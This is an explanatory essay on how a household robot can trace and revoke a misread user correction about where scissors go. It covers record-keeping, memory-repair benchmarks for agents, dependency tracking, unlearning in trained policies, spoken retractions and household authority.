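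A record detailed enough for tracing also reveals a lot about the household. It contains people's words and photographs of their home, and the list of retrievals shows when they ask for things. A guest who corrects the robot may not know that it keeps any of this. The record has to include the speaker's name because only that person can explain the remark, but the name also lets one member of the household check what another has been telling the robot.

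The robot can store less, but some traces would then fail. It could keep photographs only for corrections that led to an entry, and crop them to the relevant object. A photograph of just the drawer would show that it was full, but not that a small child was visiting. The robot could also record only the date of each retrieval, not the time, which would hide much of the daily routine and rarely affect a trace.

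Deleting everything after a month would protect privacy better, but the trained policy might still contain the 15 labels, and nobody could then find out where they came from. A reasonable compromise is to keep the words and the photograph as long as any item derived from them is in use, and to store them on the robot where the household can see them.

The planner doesn't need this archive in its prompt. When Liang and colleagues added as many old camera images as would fit, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 36.6% to 26.2%, and the input grew to about five times its length. The robot can keep the archive separate and open it only when someone wants to know why it did something.

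## Withdrawing a misread correction and what it has produced

Suppose an engineer has traced the bottom-drawer habit to Anna's remark, and Anna has confirmed that she only meant the top drawer was full that day. Deleting entry 97, "The user does not want scissors in the top drawer", is quick, but the robot may already have used it to write other entries and code, or to train its policy. Revocation means withdrawing both the entry and its effects on those other entries, the code and the policy.

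### Five ways to change the entry

| Method | What the robot does with entry 97 | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Removes it | The robot also loses anything useful in it |
| Replace | Writes "If a drawer is full, use another one" in its place | The new reading may be wrong too |
| Narrow | Adds "while the drawer is full" | The added condition may be the wrong one |
| Expire | Keeps it until a set date | It does harm until then |
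| Override | Keeps it and adds "Scissors go in the top drawer" | The two entries conflict |

The choice depends on whether the correct reading is worth remembering. If Anna wanted a different drawer just that once, the robot can delete the entry. If she would want the same thing whenever a drawer is full, replacing the entry saves her a correction the next time. Narrowing the entry also gives the right result for scissors, but it would still single out scissors when Anna's correction did not.

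An end date limits the damage even if nobody notices the misreading. In the earlier example, the narrowly filed entry spoiled an average of 5.4 of 10 later tasks. If the 10 tasks are spread evenly over 100 days and the entry expires after 30, it spoils about 1.6. But a correct preference with the same end date would also disappear, and the user would have to repeat it. Any summary or habit that the robot derived from the entry before it expired would stay in memory.

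Overriding is probably the most common method, because a user doesn't need to know that a wrong entry exists. Anna says, "Scissors go in the top drawer," and the robot stores that. If nothing links the new entry to the old one, both remain. Suppose the robot has an 80% chance of retrieving each entry, independently. It then retrieves both for 64% of tasks and only the old one for 16%. If it follows the newer entry 90% of the time when it has both, and always follows an entry it retrieves alone, it still acts on the misreading in 0.64 × 0.1 + 0.16 = 22% of tasks. Dates on the entries would help the planner choose when it retrieves both, but not when it retrieves only the old one.

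Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, measured how often software agents keep using outdated information about a user. Their benchmark, Memora, simulates conversations with ten invented professionals over a week, a month or a quarter. In the longest version, each person adds, changes or deletes information about 1,171 times, and more than a third of these operations are changes or deletions. The scoring formula for an answer is

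score = max(0, P − λ(1 − A)).

P is the share of the required current facts that the answer contains, and A is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out. The weight λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the total number of facts the scorers check. For example, an answer with all three required facts and one outdated fact scores 1 − ¼ = 0.75. A test that checked only for the current facts would give it full marks.

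Six memory agents lost an average of 18.2 points out of 300 to this penalty in the one-week version and 29.5 in the quarterly version. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 wrong recommendations by hand and found that 16 came from failing to forget outdated information. In one, a user had switched from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, and the agent recommended a historical biography. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model, so the size of the problem may differ with current models. Unlike misread corrections, the outdated preferences had once been correct, but an old entry that survives an update can mislead a planner either way. A robot also can't hedge by mentioning both preferences, because it has to pick one drawer.

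### Correct, corrupted and missing records

Deleting a wrong record can leave an agent without information it needs. Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *StateWise* with coding agents, which write and change programs. For example, a stored record may wrongly indicate that a project branch is unprotected. An agent that relies on it may overwrite the branch's history, which the project's rules forbid.

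They ran 150 cases with the language model GPT-5.6-sol, changing only one target record between conditions. In 125 cases the agent had to carry out an operation, and in 25 the right response was to stop. Overall correctness is the share of cases with a correct and safe outcome, and the unsafe action rate is the share with at least one safety violation:

| Target record | Overall correctness | Unsafe action rate |
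|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Corrupted, with StateWise repairing it | 93.3% | 0% |

Removing the corrupted record prevented more than three quarters of the unsafe actions, but overall correctness rose by less than seven percentage points. After a false statement about the branch is removed, the agent still lacks information about whether it may overwrite the branch.

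StateWise repairs a record before the agent acts:

1. It removes or changes one record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the planned action changes, the record matters for this task.
2. It checks the record's source, age and scope. If the record concerns something observable, such as a branch's settings, StateWise looks it up. If the record concerns what the developer wants, StateWise puts a specific question to the developer.
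3. It replaces a wrong value only within the scope that the evidence supports, and keeps the old value and the evidence as a history.
4. The agent plans again from the repaired memory. A separate check then allows the new action or stops it.

Agents with StateWise did better than agents that had the correct record from the start, so some of the gain probably comes from the extra checks and not from the repair. In a further experiment that isolates the lasting effect more clearly, Peng and colleagues gave agents 32 series of four tasks and reset everything except the stored memory between tasks. Agents with a corrupted record completed 1.0% of the later tasks correctly and safely, and agents with StateWise completed 92.7%.

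When a developer was asked to approve each action, there were no unsafe actions, but overall correctness was only 36.0%. The developer could block a bad action, but the record behind it stayed in memory. Similarly, a user who objects to the bottom drawer every evening may stop the robot each time without removing the record that leads it there.

These experiments used simulated developers and one wrong record at a time. For the scissors, the second step would nearly always end in a question to Anna. StateWise repairs records that directly influence the planned action, but it has no step for finding everything the agent has since derived from a wrong record.

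### Following the dependencies

Computer scientists worked on that problem long before language models. A truth maintenance system, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, stores each belief with its justifications, each of which is a set of premises that together support the belief. The belief stands as long as at least one justification has all its premises, and falls otherwise. Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version, from 1986, labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds, so several alternatives can coexist. *PACMI* (2026) applies these ideas to the written memories of software agents.

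De Kleer's version suits the four readings of "No, not in there". The decision to use another drawer on 3 March holds under any of them, so it would have four labels. The lasting rule about scissors holds only under "never scissors here". If Anna rejects that reading, the rule no longer holds, but the decision does, because the other three readings support it.

Now suppose that Anna notices the misreading early, after the robot has followed the rule only three times. By then the robot has used entry 97 to produce:

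- a summary, "Put scissors in the bottom drawer with the points facing the back, and close the drawer afterwards", which also rests on two sound corrections about the points and about closing drawers
- a code template, `put_away_scissors`, with the bottom drawer as its default
- three logged episodes in which the robot put the scissors in the bottom drawer

Deleting entry 97 leaves all of these in place, and they need different repairs.

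The summary has one justification with three premises, including entry 97, so under Doyle's rule withdrawing that entry also withdraws the summary. That would also discard the advice about the points and closing the drawer. The robot should therefore recompute the summary from the two sound corrections: "Place scissors with the points facing the back, and close the drawer afterwards." It has to start from the original corrections because a language model that only edited the old summary might keep the reference to the bottom drawer, which nothing in the text marks as wrong.

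The template contains useful code for gripping and placing scissors, so the robot can keep most of it. An engineer should remove the default, so that any program that calls the function has to specify a drawer, and then retest the function. The test must fail if the robot puts the scissors in the bottom drawer when the top one has room. Any program with its own copy of the function needs the same test.

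The three episodes are true records of what the robot did, and it may need the latest one to find the scissors. *PACMI* distinguishes retraction from deletion because an outdated record can still be the right answer to a question about the past. The robot should mark the episodes "carried out under a withdrawn rule" and exclude them when it looks for household habits.

If Ben, who also lives there, had separately told the robot to keep scissors in the bottom drawer, that preference would survive because it would have its own justification. Entry 131, the supposed household habit from the earlier example, would still not survive, because all its support leads back to entry 97. A program has to follow the links all the way to find this out. In tests on conversations, *Grounded Continuation* (2026) found indirect dependents this way that one-step searches missed, provided the links were correct.

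*Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out that a request arriving during maintenance may combine a revised fact with an older summary. The robot should therefore stop using every affected item before it rewrites any of them.

In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested dependency tracking in software agents that publish packages. In one case, an agent had verified a library that depended indirectly on a signing key. Much later, a notice announced that the key had been revoked, without mentioning the library. An agent that stored facts separately published 62% of the items with a failure further up a chain of dependencies like this one, although every record in its memory had been true when stored.

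The Tether method stores the exact items that each verdict is based on. Before the agent reads a verdict, an ordinary program searches the whole memory for failed support and changes the verdict to "unknown" if it finds any. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of those items and needed 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding every stored verdict after any failure was equally safe but took 32% more checks.

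Changing a verdict to "unknown" instead of "false" is also right for the scissors. Once "no scissors in the top drawer" is withdrawn, the robot goes back to following the instruction it receives on the day, without assuming that Anna always wants them there.

Withdrawal depends on correctly identifying the links between items. When the agent learned about dependencies and verdicts in separate sessions, the share of failing items that it published rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) warns that wrong dependency judgments lead to both missed and unnecessary revisions. According to *MemShift* (2026), a log of what an agent has read only approximates the set of items that a result depends on. As a precaution, a robot could suspend everything in such a log and use the ablation test to decide which items to restore.

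### Removing a correction from a trained policy

A trained policy has no links between a correction and what it produced. If the policy has learned from 15 wrong labels, an engineer can retrain it without them, edit the trained network, or add new corrections that contradict those labels.

Researchers judge the other methods against retraining, but retraining takes a lot of computation relative to the size of the mistake. If a policy like OLAF's trains for 1,000 epochs of 500 updates each, removing the effect of 15 labels exactly means restoring the weights from before the correction and repeating 500,000 updates. The engineer can reduce the computation per revocation by collecting several and retraining once, as long as the robot avoids the affected behaviour in the meantime.

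Even retraining may not give the robot the policy it would have had without the misreading. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, studied this with a simulated delivery robot and a simulated arm. Three scripted users took turns correcting each robot, which trained after every session. Because the users were programs, Pathak and Krishna could rerun everything without one user and use the resulting policy as the target. They divided each method's distance from this target by the difference that random variation in training causes, so a value of about 1 is as close as a method can be expected to get.

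When users took over the controls completely, deleting one user's data and retraining the delivery robot on the rest in a single mixed pass gave a distance of 1.30. Repeating the remaining sessions in their original order gave 0.91. Retraining in one pass failed by the same amount when the other users had never seen a robot influenced by the removed user, so the main cause was the loss of the training order. An engineer therefore needs a log of that order and of the random seeds.

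The result was worse when users only nudged the robot. The recorded action was then

a = (1 − α) × (robot's action) + α × (user's preferred action),

where α is the strength of the nudge. Suppose a misreading makes the arm move 2 cm to the right, and another user who wants it to move 2 cm to the left nudges it with α = 0.3. The recorded action is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 cm to the right. The user was correcting the error, but the new label still contains part of it. With nudges of this strength, repeating the sessions in order gave a distance of 1.50 for the delivery robot and 1.69 for the arm, and no other method that Pathak and Krishna tested reached the target.

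OLAF may have the same problem if it runs for several rounds, because Liu and colleagues add the movement GPT-4 chooses to the robot's own action. A later, correctly interpreted correction would then contain some of the behaviour the robot had learned from an earlier misreading. However, Pathak and Krishna did not test spoken corrections, and they removed whole users rather than single remarks.

Machine unlearning tries to avoid full retraining by editing the trained network. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared three such edits on the two real-arm policies that had learned to topple a cup from 30 bad demonstrations. "Redirecting" trains the policy towards good actions at the point where the bad demonstrations depart from the good ones. Gradient ascent trains the policy to fit the bad demonstrations less well. The simplest edit is a short period of further training on the good demonstrations:

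| Method | ACT, successes in 20 | π0.5, successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 5 | 2 |
| Retraining without the bad demonstrations | 20 | 19 |
| Redirecting | 18 | 17 |
| Further training on good demonstrations | 9 | 18 |
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 8 |

Redirecting repaired most of the behaviour on both policies. Li, Zhang and colleagues separately checked whether it had removed the influence of the bad demonstrations. They compared the edited policy's actions with those of a policy retrained without the bad demonstrations, and judged the difference against how much independent retrainings differ from each other. They also tested whether an auditor could tell from the policy's errors that it had trained on the bad demonstrations.

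On ACT, redirecting closed only about a quarter of the gap in actions at the point where the demonstrations diverged. The auditor's score was 1.000, the same as for the unedited policy, on a scale where 1 means perfect detection and 0.5 means guessing. Retrained policies averaged 0.639. Li, Zhang and colleagues could distinguish every edited ACT policy from a group of 19 retrained ones.

Eighteen successes out of 20 may be good enough for a household that only wants the robot to stop toppling cups, but not for someone who wants the robot to hold no trace of their data. The gap in actions also suggests that the edited policy may still act on the bad demonstrations in situations that the 20 trials didn't cover.

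Some of the methods that need less computation can seriously harm performance. On Pathak and Krishna's simulated arm, gradient ascent reduced task success from 76% to 54%. They also tried giving each user a small separate network that an engineer could delete later, but success fell to 2% after a deletion because the networks had learned to work together. Larger models add another difficulty. According to *VLA-Forget* (2026), unwanted behaviour in a vision-language-action model can come from the part that processes images, the part that produces actions, or the connection between them, so editing one may leave the cause in another.

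Training on a counter-correction needs no special method because the user just corrects the robot again, but the old labels remain in the data. If 15 wrong labels and 15 right ones cover the same situation, a policy trained with OLAF's objective would still make the wrong movement about half the time. The robot would need 285 right labels in total to reduce that to 5%, or 19 counter-corrections of 15 labels each. Deleting the 15 wrong labels would reduce their share to zero at once.

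Pathak and Krishna's experiments show the same effect. One simulated user had taught the delivery robot to go through a gap in a wall that all the other users disliked. The robot then continued training with only the others. The numbers below are the extra share of trips through the unwanted gap, in percentage points, compared with a robot that had never met that user:

| What happened to the old corrections | At the start | After 2 rounds | After 8 rounds |
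|---|---|---|---|
| They stayed in the training data | 66 | 18 | 10 |
| Pathak and Krishna deleted them | 66 | 2 | 1 |

Counter-corrections quickly removed most of the habit, but the old data preserved the rest. They also work only if people keep making them. The same user had taught the robot to put objects down outside the goal area, and that habit disappeared because the other users corrected it each time. Few people will correct a robot 19 times for putting scissors in the wrong drawer. The best low-effort option is probably to delete the wrong labels, train briefly on the remaining data, and then test the policy with the top drawer both full and empty.

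### Taking back an instruction in speech

To withdraw a correction, most people will start by saying something like "Actually, use the top drawer". *Do this instead* (Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built at Tufts University to handle such remarks. It looks for words such as "actually", "sorry", "no" or "I mean", and checks whether the new sentence resembles the speaker's previous one. If so, the robot stops what it is doing and replaces the old goal. After "Retrieve the block from the Alpha desk", the remark "Actually, use the Beta desk" changes only the location, because the software recognizes both desks as places.

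If a person teaching a robot a sequence says "Approach the Beta desk" and then "Actually, approach the Alpha desk", a simple recorder would save both steps, and the robot would visit the wrong desk every time it ran the sequence. The Tufts system removes the cancelled step before it saves the sequence.

The robot may also have to undo physical changes. In one demonstration, a robot had already put a soda on a plate when the person asked for a different meal. The system compared the current scene with the new goal, took the soda off the plate and then assembled the new meal. Fully revoking the scissors rule should include this step, because the scissors are still in the bottom drawer after the robot has repaired its memory. Thierauf and colleagues note that some effects, such as breaking something, are irreversible.

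Thirty people read instructions and corrections and clicked on pictures to show how they understood them. The system's interpretations matched theirs in 997 of 1,080 choices, or 92%. Agreement was lower, at 79%, for relative movements such as "Move down" followed by "Move up instead", where a listener has to decide whether to cancel the first movement before making the second.

This is good evidence that software can interpret explicit changes to a current instruction, but it doesn't show what should happen to a stored rule. "Actually, use the top drawer" could apply only to today, or it could mean that the robot has been using the wrong drawer for a month. Thierauf and colleagues mention an earlier system that let a person edit a stored sequence directly, by telling the robot to replace "move the knife forward" with "move the knife toward me" whenever it passes a knife. Such an edit is hard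 to misread, but the person has to remember what the robot stored and name the faulty step.

When a new instruction contradicts a stored rule, the robot can ask, "Do you want the top drawer just today, or should I drop my rule about scissors?" The answer determines whether the robot makes an exception or starts a revocation. Without this question, the robot could also misread the person's attempt to take back the earlier misread correction.

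### Who may revoke a rule in a shared home

Peng and colleagues require each repair to rest on evidence from a person or source with authority over the fact in question. A single entry about the drawer can mix three questions that this rule separates. The robot can check with its camera whether the drawer is full. Only Anna can say what she meant on 3 March. Where scissors should go from now on affects everyone who uses them, so Ben should have a say too.

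Ben should therefore be able to give his own preference without changing the robot's record of Anna's. If he says "I want them in the top drawer", the robot can do this for his requests and ask him and Anna about a common rule. A guest could change where the robot puts things during a visit, but not delete a resident's entries. If Anna has moved out, nobody can confirm what she meant, so the robot would do better to let her entry expire or ask the remaining residents what they want now.

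Anna may also want the robot to forget her words entirely when she leaves. Deleting her data can conflict with correcting a misreading, because a correction can keep the old records and mark them, while a privacy deletion has to remove the originals, derived items and temporary copies. Pathak and Krishna recommend first using the training log to remove a user's influence, then deleting the log and every saved policy that contains that user.

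Guessing from the robot's behaviour is an unreliable way to decide whose corrections to remove. Pathak and Krishna tested whether they could use their logs to identify which of six users had most influenced a behaviour. When users took over the controls, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings was only 0.25, about the same as from counting each user's corrections. The logs worked much better for identifying one clearly harmful user out of three, succeeding in 85% to 95% of runs. All of these users were scripted. Peng and colleagues leave changing authority and overlapping scopes to future work, and no one has yet tested any of these rules in real households.

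### When the rule was right after all

Anna might have spoken because a small child was visiting and could reach the top drawer. The stored rule would then be close to what she meant, and revoking it could lead to an injury. The experiment by Peng and colleagues gives some idea of this risk. Agents without the correct record took unsafe actions in 9.3% of cases, compared with none for agents that had it.

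Let s be the probability that the suspicious rule is sound. If keeping a misread rule spoils 5.4 tasks, and removing a sound one costs as much as L spoiled tasks, removing the rule makes sense only if

s < 5.4 / (5.4 + L).

If the risk to a child counts as much as 100 misplaced pairs of scissors, the limit is about 5%. The robot should then keep the rule unless it is at least 95% sure that it misread the correction. For a preference about mugs, with L = 5.4, just over 50% would be enough to withdraw the rule.

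The two mistakes also differ in how soon somebody notices them. A misread rule that stays in force annoys people, and one of them may eventually complain. If the robot wrongly removes a safety rule, each evening without an accident makes the rule seem unnecessary, so the mistake can go unnoticed for longer.

Automatic withdrawal can be riskier for prohibitions than for permissions. The records in the Tether experiment are permissions, such as "this library passed its check". Withdrawing one makes the agent more careful, whereas withdrawing a prohibition such as "no scissors in the top drawer" gives the robot more freedom. A program that treats the two alike could remove a safeguard whenever any of the support for it came into doubt. If a prohibition may protect someone, the robot should keep following it during the investigation and ask the speaker or another responsible adult before dropping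 it.

If a language model has merged Anna's misread remark with a sound warning to keep blades away from children, withdrawing the remark removes the justification for the combined sentence, and the warning is lost too. If the robot stores each safety rule separately, with its original words, it can withdraw the mistake about the drawer without affecting the rules.
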